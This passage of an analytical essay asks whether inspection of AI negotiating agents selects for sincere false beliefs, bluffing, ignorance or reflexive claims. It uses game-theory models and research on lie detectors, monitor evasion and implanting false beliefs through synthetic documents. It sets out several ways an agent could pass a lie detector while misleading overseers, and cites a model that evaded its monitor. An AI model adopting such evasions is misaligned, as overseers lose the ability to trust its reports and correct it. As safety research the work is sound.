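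This model has no deluded players. A deluded claimant would have weak files but believe they were strong. If inspection reveals only its confidence, the defendant will think its case is strong. If inspection also reveals the files, the defendant's device could refuse to pay 45 and take the case to court. The deluded claimant would then get 25, while an accurate claimant with the same weak files would get 40 by disclosing them under the agreement. But the defendant would have to be bound to do this, since going to court costs it 55 instead of 45. So the disclosure argument favours accuracy when inspection reveals the evidence behind a belief and the other side can commit not to reward errors.

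### What silence gives away

Without a conditional deal, a claimant with a weak case gains nothing by opening its files. It could refuse, but the defendant might infer from the refusal that the case is weak.

In the simplest setting, inspection can reward accurate belief. Suppose claimants have a 60%, 50% or 40% chance of winning, in equal numbers, and the defendant assumes that anyone who stays silent has the average chance of the silent group. At first that average is 50%, so the claimants with a 60% chance open their files to get better offers. The average among the rest falls to 45%, so the claimants with a 50% chance do the same. Only those with a 40% chance stay silent, and the defendant can infer their chance from that. Economists call this unraveling. Similarly, an agent with a weak case would be no better off refusing inspection than allowing it.

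However, unraveling depends on the defendant knowing that the claimant could have opened its files at little cost. DiGiovanni and Clifton review several ways unraveling can fail. The defendant may not be sure that the claimant can prove anything, disclosure may be expensive, or it may expose a weak point, in which case strong claimants stay silent too. Their earlier paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), shows that selective disclosure can restore unraveling. If a strong claimant can prove its strength without revealing its weak point, it will, and silence becomes a sign of weakness again. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that AI agents may not be able to disclose selectively if disclosure means sharing all the parameters of a neural network that lacks cleanly separated modules.

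Sometimes everybody prefers to stay silent. The earlier paper describes an auction in which two firms both pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins the prize. Each firm knows its own valuation of the prize but not its rival's. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its valuation, so silence doesn't indicate whether a firm's valuation is high or low.

Current AI agents seem closer to these exceptions than to the simple case. Their developers have good reasons to keep the weights secret, and they can't easily reveal one part of a network while hiding the rest. An agent's refusal to be inspected is therefore weak evidence that it has something to hide. Refusal should become stronger evidence as selective disclosure improves.

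### Correction by overseers

If a developer inspects its negotiating agent and finds that it assigns a 60% probability to something the developer knows the evidence puts at 40%, it can retrain the agent or tell it the right figure. If the agent instead represents 40% internally and reports 60%, the developer can intervene only if it detects the lie, which it may fail to do. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that lie detectors validated on models prompted to lie may not transfer to models that learned to lie through fine-tuning. An overseer who checks for both problems may therefore find it easier to correct false beliefs that an agent holds openly than to uncover true beliefs that it conceals. Over time, this would leave agents that have accurate beliefs but do not necessarily report them honestly.

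To correct an error, though, the overseer has to know the truth, and a lie detector won't provide it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer that its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers sample five answers to each question and discard the question if the model's answer is wrong. This is sensible, because they want to know whether a detector can recover something the model knows but denies. But it means that they use an answer key to identify sincere errors and never test the detectors on them.

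The negotiator's developer doesn't know the correct estimate. A single verdict can't show whether 60% or 40% was better, and the gap would reach two standard errors only after about 25 similar verdicts. The developer might not get that many, because when the false belief works, the defendant pays 45 and the case never reaches a judge, leaving no verdict to test the belief against. The developer could still compare its agent's estimates with those of independent lawyers, or test the agent on old cases that did go to trial.

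The overseer also needs a reason to act. The claimant's company receives 45 because its agent is wrong, and would receive about 25 if it were right, so the company might discover the error and leave it alone. A developer that supplied negotiators to both sides would be more likely to fix it, because such errors could leave both customers unhappy. If the claimant's agent put the claimant's chance of winning at 60% and the defendant's agent put it at 20%, the defendant would offer no more than 35 and the claimant would take no less than 45. The two sides would then go to court and waste 30.

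Some overseers have other reasons to want an AI to be wrong. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) points out that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, and that developers have extensive control over what these systems see and believe. A test of how a model behaves when it thinks the stakes are real works only if the model doesn't know it is being tested. The draft would allow a company to create versions of a model that believe another company trained them, or that don't know they are AIs. Its main restriction is that the company may not deceive these versions with false offers of cooperation, except in some safety tests.

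This history of deception could make honest correction harder. An agent told that its chance is really 40% might suspect a test, or a trick by the defendant. Forethought proposes that companies reserve a pair of markers for statements they vouch for, strip those markers from everyone else's messages, and keep a log that a compliance officer reviews each quarter. A developer could avoid the problem by retraining the agent instead of persuading it, but would still have to know the right answer and want the agent to have it.

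The arguments from commitment and conditional disclosure depend on how a rival responds to what it reads in the agent. The argument from correction is mainly about overseers, and it applies even if no rival ever inspects the agent. The defendant would gladly correct the claimant's agent, because that could save the defendant almost 20, but it can only argue with the agent, not retrain it. The claimant's company may be able to have the agent retrained, but it profits from the error.

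## The case that inspection rewards having nothing incriminating to read

An agent with no belief about its chances in court gives an overseer no false belief to correct. It also gives a lie detector nothing to find, because the detector checks for a belief that contradicts what the agent said. The claimant's agent can say 60% and pass either because it believes 60% or because it has no estimate. Selection acts on the reading, so it favours any state that passes inspection. A full false belief is only one such state, and it may have drawbacks.

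Suppose a developer trains 100 negotiators that all claim a 60% chance when the evidence supports 40%. Ninety are bluffing, nine hold no estimate at all, and one believes what it says. A perfect lie detector removes the 90 bluffers. The share of sincere believers rises from 1% to 10%, and the share with no estimate rises from 9% to 90%. Inspection has helped both types equally, since each share grew tenfold. Negotiators with no estimate are more common only because training produced more of them. Which type prevails in the long run depends on how easily training produces each and how well each negotiates.

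### Four responses to a lie detector

In a 2023 forum exchange, eggsyntax, a safety researcher who posts under that name, argued that a detector that reads a model's internals should be hard to fool, because the model's activations should physically represent its lies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that every use of such a detector adds to the pressure on models to make it stop working. He listed four ways in which people respond to lie detectors and to punishment for lying, and he expected AI systems to show something similar:

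- They avoid knowing. Someone who never learns the truth can't lie about it.
- They come to believe the falsehood.
- They stop regarding the statement as a lie. A job applicant who claims to be excited about the work may think that nobody was asking for a true answer.
- They learn to lie convincingly enough to beat the detector.

Believing the falsehood is the only outcome that the sincere-error hypothesis predicts. Mowshowitz considered this outcome dangerous because a model that had deliberately adopted false beliefs would be deceiving itself as well as its overseers.

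The list leaves out honesty, which can work for a strong enough player. Mowshowitz once played a series of Diplomacy games in which everyone knew the other players would gang up on him if he broke his word. He still won or shared a two-way draw in most of them. He argued that a lie detector won't stop an AI that is much better at the game than its opponents. This also means some agents will pass inspection because they never needed to bluff.

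eggsyntax doubted that human responses were a good guide to what AI would do. People often gain more from thinking whatever brings them acceptance and status than from thinking what is true, and human cognition developed under that pressure. AI systems will face pressures of their own, which needn't produce the same habits. Even people who deceive themselves usually seem to keep track of the truth somewhere, and a network that did this would hold separate accurate and distorted representations, which an inspector might be able to find.

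This reply works better against self-deception than against the other responses. A person may need a social motive to adopt a flattering falsehood, but an agent can be ignorant because nobody gave it the files, and it can pick up a stock phrase because using it was rewarded. Developers also train many models on human approval, which is a social pressure of a sort. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that training with a lie detector produced honesty or evasion depending on the set-up, and acknowledges that the detector doesn't remove the incentive to lie. A model can still be rewarded for a lie that people like if the detector misses it.

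### Not knowing

The claimant's company could keep its negotiator away from the case files. Suppose that half of the company's cases have a 60% chance of success and half have 40%. The negotiator knows this but can't tell which kind it has, so it puts its chance of success at 50%, says so, and should refuse any offer below 35. Its estimate is reasonable given what it knows, so an inspector would find neither a lie nor a mistake in its reasoning.

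Ignorance can even help an agent hold out for more when the case is weak. A defendant who knows this would still rather pay the ignorant agent 35 than lose 55 in court. An informed agent would have got 26, and one who wrongly believed the case was strong would have got 45. But the ignorant agent would also accept 35 for a strong case, where an informed agent would hold out for 45. Across an equal mix of weak and strong cases, the company gains almost nothing by keeping its negotiator ignorant.

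The company would do better to withhold the files only when they are bad, which would get it 35 for weak cases and 45 for strong ones. However, an agent that knew about this policy would infer from missing files that the case was weak, and would lower its estimate to 40%. So the company would have to hide the policy as well, or train the agent not to draw the inference. The agent's 50% estimate would then be too high by design, and would persist because it was profitable. That is already a distorted belief, though a milder one than 60%.

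The defendant can also easily respond by sending the agent the case law. A deluded agent might find reasons to dismiss it, but an agent that merely lacks information has no reason to. The uninformed agent could refuse to read anything the defendant sends, but if it refuses because it suspects bad news, an inspector might detect that suspicion. The refusal would also have to hold under pressure, so the defendant would have one more commitment to verify.

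Training seems unlikely to produce this kind of ignorance by itself. A language model that has learned a lot of law and has read the files will tend to form some estimate, because the estimate is useful for other parts of its job. It is simpler to have one agent assess the case and another negotiate. The company then still has an accurate forecast when deciding how much to spend on lawyers. An overseer who inspected only the negotiator would find nothing wrong, so the overseer would also have to inspect the assessor and find out who decided what the negotiator could see.

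Mowshowitz raised a more serious version of the problem. An AI might not know that its actions will lead to a catastrophe, or several AIs might together cause one without any of them doing anything hostile. In either case, there would be no harmful intentions for a detector to find.

### Words without a belief

Mowshowitz gives an example of someone who no longer thinks of a statement as a lie: a poker player who has studied with a solver, a program that calculates good strategies. The player might deny that a raise was a bluff, because the solver's strategy is to raise with that hand. A negotiating agent might similarly treat "60%" as the customary opening claim. Mowshowitz also described Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as agreeing with whatever people wanted and deciding later which of his statements were true. If that description is right, Bankman-Fried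 may have had no settled belief or plan for a statement to contradict when he made it.

Whether such an agent passes inspection depends on what the inspector is looking for. If it represents 40% while saying 60%, a detector that compares statements with beliefs should flag it. Smith and colleagues are mainly interested in strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. An agent that says 60% out of convention may not be attempting this, so a detector of strategic deception might not flag it.

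A pure reflex would pass either test because it involves no estimate and no plan to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues warn that even a detector that caught every case of strategic deception might miss reflexes, since the two may have little in common internally.

A reflex may not help the claimant. If the defendant can see that the agent says "60%" with no estimate behind it, it will ignore the statement and try to find out what determines which offers the agent accepts. If the agent makes that decision by a separate calculation that starts from 40%, the defendant can offer 26. Passing an overseer's lie detector doesn't persuade the defendant that the agent will go to court.

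A reflex could cover the agent's decisions as well as its words. Training might leave the agent with a habit of rejecting any offer below 45, and a defendant who could verify that habit would have to treat it like a rule. But habits may depend on narrow cues. Smith and colleagues note that most language models are trained to refuse certain kinds of requests, but vary widely in whether they reason about a request or respond to a superficial trigger. An agent that rejects 40 in cash might accept 30 in cash plus a discount worth 10 on another licence, because its training never included an offer of that kind. An agent that believed it had a 60% chance of winning would add up the two parts and refuse.

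The main advantage of a false belief over a reflex in bargaining is that the belief can guide decisions in situations that training didn't cover, and a rival that reads it can predict a refusal without testing every possible offer. A written rule could have the same advantage if it required the agent to value the whole package before comparing it with 45.

### What training can reach

A belief that can do this is probably harder to produce. If the claimant's agent is to believe 60% and act on it consistently, that number has to fit with what it believes about the precedents, the judge and the patent itself. Otherwise the agent will contradict itself when asked a related question. Training that rewards the agent for saying 60% and passing a lie detector can succeed by attaching a phrase to a cue, without changing the agent's other beliefs.

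Some evidence suggests that training takes shortcuts of this sort. The loan-assessment model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more harshly and got past its monitor, with no sign that its beliefs about them had changed. Smith and colleagues also cite Arditi and Chughtai, who found evidence that a simple mechanism triggered an apparently complex behaviour. Neither case involved a choice between a reflex and a false belief, so they only make the shortcut more plausible.

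A false belief might be easier to reach when the evidence is ambiguous. A model could move an estimate from 55% to 60% just by interpreting a few precedents slightly generously, without creating a contradiction that would reveal the shift. Language models' training data also contains many examples of people rationalising, though Mowshowitz guessed that this wouldn't matter much in the end.

It also matters whether developers use the readings during training or only afterwards. Neel Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, reports two opposing intuitions about this. His own was that a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to improve how its behavior scores. This changes the model's internals but doesn't reward it for making them look innocent. So a model whose outputs showed no sign of deception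 might still be easy to catch by reading its internals. Nanda wrote that if sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that their tools would miss. He was therefore much more excited about inspecting finished models than about using interpretability tools in training, where he expected the pressure to break them.

One reader reversed the comparison, arguing that a model more capable than its overseers is more like an adult whose mind a group of five-year-olds is trying to read, and that an adult would have a fairly good idea of how to get past them. But even a very capable model would need to know something about its own internals to use that advantage, and Nanda argues that training doesn't ordinarily teach it this.

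The opposing intuition was that a mind that knows it is being read may not find it very hard to avoid incriminating thoughts. People often act on habit without thinking through what they are doing, and a model might likewise take harmful actions without any deceptive thought at the time. People with this intuition tended to prefer using the tools during training, hoping to steer it away from deceptive models altogether. The tools would catch a crude deceiver even if a sophisticated one might evade them, and training might be unable to produce the sophisticated kind without passing through the crude kind first.

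That hope is reasonable for agents that start out as clumsy bluffers. Inspection offers less protection against an agent that says 60% by reflex or has believed 60% from the start, because such an agent may never have had a deceptive thought for the tools to penalise. Penalising bluffs could even push training towards either kind of agent.

Keeping the tools out of training avoids that pressure but leaves another. eggsyntax conceded that if developers delete every model they catch lying and train a replacement, they will eventually get a good liar, though this should be much slower than training a single model against the detector. eggsyntax likened the difference to that between biological evolution and cultural change. Mowshowitz thought the pressure would still add up, because it includes every decision anyone makes about which models to build, use, alter or shut down. In the patent case,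 companies would be choosing among negotiators that had already passed inspection. If they chose on settlements alone, an agent with an empty phrase and a minimum of 25 would lose out to one that held firm at 45, whether because of a false belief or a rule.

An overseer would find less inside a model that acts on a reflex than inside one that openly holds a false belief, but the reflex may be easier to catch from the model's behaviour. Smith and colleagues make this argument about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, which developers can measure in its behaviour and reduce through ordinary training. The claimant's developer could likewise give its agent a hundred cases of varying strength and see whether it claims a 60% chance in all of them.

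## How accurate inspection must be, and what a false belief costs

Rivals in the examples so far have read the other side either perfectly or not at all. Real inspection would catch some distortions and miss others. The value of a false belief then depends on how often rivals recognise it, and on how much harm it does when the agent relies on it in other decisions.

### A distortion that rivals sometimes see

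Heller and Winter consider imperfect observation in an appendix, where p is the probability that a player notices that its opponent has switched to a different belief. A player that doesn't notice keeps doing what it did before.

In the quantity game, two accurate firms each make 1/3 and earn 1/9. Suppose one of them comes to believe that its rival makes less than it really does, and raises its own output to 1/3 + e. If the rival notices, it cuts its output by e/2, and the deluded firm earns:

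1/9 + e/6 − e²/2

If the rival doesn't notice, it keeps making 1/3, and the deluded firm earns:

1/9 − e²

Heller and Winter use these payoffs to show that a small enough distortion is profitable at any p above zero. They don't work out the best distortion, or the thresholds given below for full delusion, bluffing and the spread of deluded firms, but all of these follow from their example with some algebra. Weighting the two payoffs by p and 1 − p gives the expected change in profit:

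pe/6 − e²(1 − p/2)

The gain grows in proportion to the distortion e, and the loss grows with e². When e is tiny, the loss is negligible next to the gain, so a slight error raises profit even if rivals rarely notice it. The change in profit is greatest at e = p/(12 − 6p), where it equals p²/(144 − 72p).

| Chance that the rival sees the distortion | Best overproduction (e) | What the firm then believes its rival makes | Gain from the best distortion | Gain from full distortion (e = 1/6) |
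|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.222 | 0.0023 | −0.0069 |
| 0.9 | 0.136 | 0.061 | 0.0102 | 0.0097 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.0139 | 0.0139 |

The full distortion, which convinces a firm that its rival makes nothing, raises the firm's profit only if p exceeds 2/3. Badly deluded agents therefore benefit only when inspection is good, while mediocre inspection favours mildly optimistic ones. The gains from mild optimism are small. When rivals notice half the time, the best distortion raises profit by about 2%, and when they notice a tenth of the time, by less than 0.1%. At that level, luck would probably affect which agents companies kept more than beliefs would.

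These figures hold only if rivals never mistake an accurate firm for a deluded one. A rival that made this mistake would cut its output to 1/4, and an accurate firm that kept producing 1/3 would then earn 5/36 (about 0.139), more than a deluded firm ever earns. If rivals misjudged 10% of accurate firms, full distortion would pay only if they recognised more than about 73% of deluded ones.

Inspection can be far less reliable in a negotiation like the patent dispute than in the quantity game and still make full delusion profitable, because a deluded claimant loses very little when the defendant doesn't recognise its sincerity. Suppose the defendant offers 45 when it can confirm that the claimant believes its chances are 60%, and otherwise assumes a bluff and offers 26. This policy makes sense if fewer than about two-thirds of the claims the defendant can't confirm are sincere. A sincere claimant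 that gets the low offer goes to court, where it gets 25 on average. An accurate claimant would have taken the 26, so the false belief costs only 1, compared with a gain of 19 when the defendant confirms it. The belief is therefore profitable as long as the defendant confirms it more than 5% of the time.

### What the error costs elsewhere

An agent rarely uses a belief for only one purpose. A firm that thinks its rival produces nothing, for example, might turn down a useful partnership with it. Suppose any distortion, however small, costs the firm 0.005, or about 4.5% of its ordinary profit. Even the best distortion then raises profit only if rivals notice it more than about 69% of the time. If the loss is greater than 1/72 (about 0.0139), no distortion raises profit, even under perfect inspection, and selection should favour accurate firms.

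Fixed losses like this weaken the case for false belief the most. Many other losses grow with the square of the error, because an agent that chooses slightly more or less than the best amount of something usually loses very little. Such losses make the best distortion smaller but don't eliminate it, so agents may end up slightly wrong rather than accurate even when false beliefs hurt them elsewhere.

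In the patent case, the cost depends on how many other decisions the agent's overconfidence affects. Suppose it also overestimates its chances with the company's smaller patents, which would bring in royalties of 30 from defendants that never settle. With a real chance of 40%, a lawsuit is worth 12 before legal fees of 15, so the company shouldn't sue. An agent that believes the chance is 60% expects 18 and sues, losing 3 on average each time. Seven of these lawsuits would lose 21 on average, more than the 19 that the agent gained by getting 45 instead of 26.

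The company could avoid those losses by leaving another agent to decide when to sue. A false belief does little harm in a specialist whose other decisions don't depend on it, but much more in an agent that runs the whole legal department. That agent also has more chances to discover its mistake. Heller and Winter expect learning to move beliefs towards reality when a distortion harms its holder or the evidence is decisive. Seven lost lawsuits in a row should make an agent doubt its estimate, but they wouldn't quite be decisive, since a claimant with a 60% chance of winning each case would lose seven in a row about once in 600 tries.

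### Bluffs that get through

Imperfect inspection also lets some bluffs succeed. In the quantity game, a successful bluff earns 9/64, a sincere error that the rival recognises earns 1/8, and a bluff that the rival catches earns 1/9.

If rivals catch a share q of bluffs, a bluffer earns on average:

9/64 − 17q/576

This falls below 1/8 when q exceeds 9/17, or about 53%, so inspection would have to catch slightly more than half of all bluffs before selection favoured sincere believers over bluffers.

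The calculation assumes that rivals always recognise a sincere belief. If they mistake some sincere believers for bluffers, they keep producing 1/3, and those believers earn only 1/12. If rivals misjudge 10% of sincere believers, they have to catch about 67% of bluffs for sincerity to win. If they misjudge a third, sincere believers earn no more on average than a bluffer who is always caught. False beliefs will therefore spread in place of bluffs only if the instrument is good at recognising sincere agents as well as catching bluffers.

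It also assumes that rivals believe every bluff they don't catch. A rival that knew many bluffers passed inspection would trust a clean reading less and wouldn't cut its output all the way to 1/4. This would hurt both bluffers and sincere believers, so the 53% figure applies best where bluffers are still rare or rivals accept the instrument's readings without question.

In the patent dispute, a successful bluff and a recognised sincere belief both earn 45, so bluffing has no such initial advantage. If the defendant wrongly doubts 10% of sincere claimants, sincere belief does better than bluffing once the defendant catches more than about 10.5% of bluffers.

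A bluffer who is caught in the quantity game loses only the chance of a higher profit. Without a further penalty, bluffing does better than honesty at every detection rate short of 100%. If each caught bluffer also paid a fine of 0.01, sincere false belief would overtake bluffing when rivals caught about 40% of bluffs instead of 53%. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about penalties from a different model, in which agents compete for resources with their neighbours in a network. Bluffing tended to evolve to a higher level than overconfidence, but was generally less resistant to punishment. An overseer that penalises lies but not sincere errors could therefore push agents towards those errors with less accurate inspection than rivals would need.

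### How many agents can be deluded

A false belief that pays when it is rare may stop paying when it is common, because two fully deluded firms that meet earn nothing. Take again the population of accurate and fully deluded firms that meet at random and can all read each other. If the deluded share is x, a deluded firm earns on average:

(1 − x)/8

An accurate firm earns 1/9 when it meets another accurate firm and 1/16 when it meets a deluded one, so its average is:

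(1 − x)/9 + x/16

The two are equal when x is 2/11 (about 18%), which is why the mix settles there.

Less accurate inspection lowers this limit. If rivals recognise a deluded firm with probability p, and otherwise produce 1/3 regardless of how many deluded firms they have met, the deluded share settles at (6p − 4)/(7p + 4). This is about 14% when p is 0.9 and 8% when p is 0.8. It reaches zero when p is 2/3, because full distortion is then no longer profitable even for a single newcomer.

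The limit disappears if only one side of the market can be deluded, and Heller and Winter's appendix gives an equilibrium of this kind for every level of observation. The first firm makes 1/(3 − p), convinced that its rival makes (1 − p)/(3 − p) whatever the rival really does. The second firm has accurate beliefs and responds by making (2 − p)/(6 − 2p). The first firm's profit is:

(2 − p)/(2(3 − p)²)

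The appendix omits the square in this formula, but correctly states that the profit rises from 1/9 towards 1/8 as p goes from 0 to 1. The accurate firm's profit falls from 1/9 to 1/16.

When p is 0.5, the stubborn firm makes 0.4 and earns 0.12. A lone newcomer to an accurate population could earn at most about 0.113 at the same level of observation. The stubborn firm earns more because rivals used to stubborn firms expect them to make 0.4, and cut back even when they can't read the firm they are facing. Inspection now serves mainly to expose any firm that departs from the usual behaviour. So a false belief can become more profitable after it has spread through one side of a market, and rivals' expectations can partly replace inspection as the reason they cut back.

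Heller and Winter find that many of their general results hold at any level of observation, p. Biased beliefs still bring no advantage when one side's gain is the other's loss, and equilibria still generally involve wishful thinking in the same two kinds of game. Their results about how far biased beliefs can move players from ordinary behaviour are more fragile, and Heller and Winter establish most of them only for p close to 1. The equilibria in these results depend on players punishing any opponent that changes its beliefs, which deters changes only if players see enough of them.

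### Overconfidence that pays unseen

In the quantity game, a false belief that nobody notices can only lower its holder's profit. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2011) describe a contest in which an unnoticed bias can benefit its holder.

Two individuals can each claim a resource worth r. If only one does, it gets the resource without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one gets the resource. Each claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger, but its estimate of the other's strength is off by a fixed amount ε, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. An overconfident individual also adds an amount k to its estimate of its own strength.

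Suppose that ε is 2 and one individual is stronger than the other by 1. If the stronger one sees its own strength accurately, half the time it will think the other is ahead by 1 and walk away from a resource it could have won. An individual that overrates itself by 2 never makes that mistake, but it will sometimes fight an opponent that is stronger by 3, and lose. Whether overconfidence is beneficial depends on how much the resource is worth compared with the harm from fighting.

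Johnson and Fowler find that if r/c is above 3/2, the only equilibrium is a population in which everyone is overconfident by exactly ε. Between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and an unbiased population is also possible if the errors are small enough. Below 1/3, everyone may be underconfident, or very underconfident individuals may coexist with unbiased ones.

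When the size of the errors followed a normal distribution, overconfidence won at a ratio of only about 0.7. Below that, underconfidence won, and an unbiased population was an equilibrium only when benefits and harms balanced exactly. The threshold stayed at about 0.7 with three contestants, and fell to about 0.45 when a fight harmed the winner only a fifth as much as the loser.

Nobody in this model can see anyone else's confidence, so nobody can use it to bluff or otherwise influence what opponents believe. Johnson and Fowler point out that any advantage from impressing others would add to the one they describe. If they are right, AI agents competing for resources could become overconfident even without inspection.

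However, the unbiased individuals in the model are not very good at making decisions. They know their own strength, but they claim only when they think they are ahead, regardless of what is at stake. Consider an individual facing an overconfident opponent that seems to be ahead by slightly less than ε. If the errors are small, two possibilities are about equally likely. In one, the opponent is really weaker and will claim half the time, so claiming is worth r − c/2 on average. In the other, the opponent is much stronger and will always claim, so claiming costs c. The average of the two is:

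r/2 − 3c/4

This is positive when r/c is above 3/2, which is Johnson and Fowler's threshold. An individual with no illusions about its strength could do this calculation and claim in the same cases as the overconfident one. In their supplement, Johnson and Fowler show that overconfident individuals behave as if they had weighed the expected outcome of a risky choice. They suggest that evolution may have favoured the bias because it is a shortcut that takes less effort. That reason is weaker for an AI agent that can estimate the odds with little effort.

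In this contest, instruments that revealed strength more accurately would reduce overconfidence, because its equilibrium amount equals ε, the error in judging an opponent's strength. With no error, the weaker side would always give way and nobody would need to fight. In the quantity game, by contrast, greater visibility makes a larger distortion profitable, because rivals see the distorted agent's commitment to a course of action. Inspecting an AI agent could reveal both its real abilities, which would discourage overconfidence, and its opinion of them, which would encourage it.

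Johnson and Fowler count litigation among the contests their model covers. The patent dispute has 100 at stake and legal costs of 15 for each side, a ratio of about 6.7, which is well above any of their thresholds. But the two companies can settle, which the contestants in the model can't do, and each company already knows how strong the case is.

### When agents can also get better at deceiving

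All these calculations fix the accuracy of inspection in advance, but if bluffing is advantageous, selection may also produce agents that are better at it. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let the ability to deceive evolve together with agents' preferences. Their agents differ in preferences rather than beliefs, but a visible preference can commit an agent to a course of action much as a false belief can.

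Each agent has preferences and a level of cognitive skill, n. Higher levels require more resources. When two agents of different levels meet, the more skilled one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, the deceiver sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about the deceiver's next move. Otherwise, both agents see each other's preferences and make their best replies. Agents act on their preferences, but selection depends on their material payoffs.

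Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the lowest available ratio of what a level of skill costs to the probability that it works on the least skilled opponents:

c = min kₙ / q(n, 1), for levels n of 2 and above

They prove that in almost all games, a population can be stable only if everyone plays the outcome with the highest total payoff. If players can also punish one another severely enough, such an outcome is stable exactly when no player can gain more than c by departing from it. Nobody in that stable population invests in deception.

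In the quantity game with a finite list of possible quantities, the two firms do best together as a cartel in which each makes 1/4 and earns 1/8. A firm that secretly made 3/8 would earn 9/64, a gain of 1/64 (about 0.016). If the skill needed to deceive a rival costs 0.004 and deception works 40% of the time, the effective cost per success is 0.01. This is less than the gain, so deceivers can invade. If better inspection cuts their success rate to 20%, the effective cost rises to 0.02, which exceeds the gain, and the cartel holds.

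Firms in this population prefer to make 1/4, and they flood the market when they can see that a rival will do anything else. A firm visibly committed to making 1/2 would therefore earn nothing from them, whether the commitment came from a false belief or an unusual preference. In the original quantity game, the false belief is profitable only if rivals respond to it by cutting their own output.

Heller and Mohlin's generic games have no stable state when deception takes too little effort. They conjecture that such populations might cycle endlessly between one phase where nearly everyone is naive and cooperative and another where agents of different skill levels coexist and do worse overall. If AI agents behaved this way, the rate at which inspection catches bluffs might never stay above or below a threshold such as 53%.

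Whether selection favors sincere false beliefs over bluffing depends largely on how much an agent loses by becoming skilled at deception, which Heller and Mohlin's model doesn't estimate. They suggest that an agent that puts effort into deceiving others has less left for other skills and makes worse decisions outside the game. A false belief can also make an agent's other decisions worse. The outcome would then depend on which is the larger handicap, the bluffer's neglected skills or the believer's mistakes, and neither model shows which would be larger in an AI system.

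Heller and Mohlin also consider agents that sometimes fail to see each other's preferences even when nobody is deceiving anyone. An outcome is then unstable if a player could gain by departing from it. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation isn't stable at any level of observation below 100%, however large the penalty for deception. The cartel in the quantity game would be unstable for the same reason. By contrast, if rivals recognised a deluded firm 99% of the time, the best distortion in an otherwise accurate population would still gain 0.0135, compared with 0.0139 under perfect inspection. Heller and Mohlin use a demanding definition of stability, and they suggest that a weaker one, or a model of how populations change over time, may suit these cases better.

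## Whether a false belief can be made to act and read like knowledge

To profit from believing that it has a 60% chance in court, an agent must be able to believe it. The belief must determine which offers the agent refuses, survive the defendant's arguments, and look to an inspector like the agent's other beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tests whether developers can give a language model false beliefs that meet these conditions. It defines "belief depth" as the degree to which an implanted belief behaves like real knowledge, and assesses it by three criteria. The model should use the belief in tasks that involve it only indirectly (generality), keep it after thinking harder or being challenged (robustness), and represent it internally the way it represents things it really knows.

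They used 24 false facts of varying plausibility. Nine were egregious, for example that Western intelligence fabricated the Berlin Wall, or that professional bakers heat their ovens to 450°F for cakes (350°F is normal). Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Five were false versions of events from before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. In one, Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment that they actually rejected in 2022. The last five concerned events after the cutoff, so the model had no data to contradict them. In one of these, the Assad government crushed the uprising that in fact toppled it in December 2024.

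The researchers worked mainly with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and tried three ways of changing its beliefs. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions for each fact and kept the most effective set. For mechanistic editing, they used the AlphaEdit algorithm, which finds a layer where the network stores an association, such as the one between cakes and 350°F, and changes the weights to link the subject to something else.

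The third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, started with a several-paragraph description of a world where the false fact is true. A language model listed the kinds of documents that would exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then generated ideas for specific documents of each kind, wrote them and revised them. The researchers then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic text for one fact came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate.

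### Using the false fact

To test whether the false belief generalized, the researchers gave each model tasks that depended on the false fact but didn't ask about it. A model meant to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer was consistent with the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded answers that were too ambiguous to classify.

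Prompting and document training both produced models that used the false facts widely, though less so when the facts were egregiously false. Mechanistic editing did badly, often changing one consequence of a fact but leaving the rest of the model's beliefs unchanged.

One subtle falsehood was that traders unconsciously place their orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the document-trained model added a Fibonacci component to the code. When asked to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance, it answered $66 million and cited the invented Fibonacci research as a reason for the demand, although the question hadn't mentioned Fibonacci. The prompted and edited models each estimated about $23 million. Single answers can differ for many reasons, so the gap doesn't prove much, but the document-trained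 model clearly used the false belief in a calculation only distantly related to it.

The results for events after the cutoff deserve somewhat less weight, because the original model often agreed with the false versions before anyone had altered it. The researchers had picked real events that were surprising, which made the false versions sound likely.

When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied training documents with the same number of paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions but used the fact much less in indirect tasks. This weakens the idea that a negotiator could acquire a deep false belief from rewards alone. If training reinforces the 60% claim only during settlement talks, the agent might repeat the number readily but not use it to value an unusual offer.

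### Holding it under pressure

The researchers then told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. This lowered belief only slightly in the document-trained models but substantially in the prompted ones. The prompted model immediately gave the correct result of the Kansas vote, while the document-trained one repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. In debates where Claude spent four turns pointing out contradictions, document-trained models usually kept their beliefs and defended them with details from the invented world. Surrounding a question with up to ten distracting clauses didn't weaken the beliefs either, which is some evidence that the models weren't just reacting to a keyword.

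The results were weakest for egregiously false facts. A model that used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems could still identify the law as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

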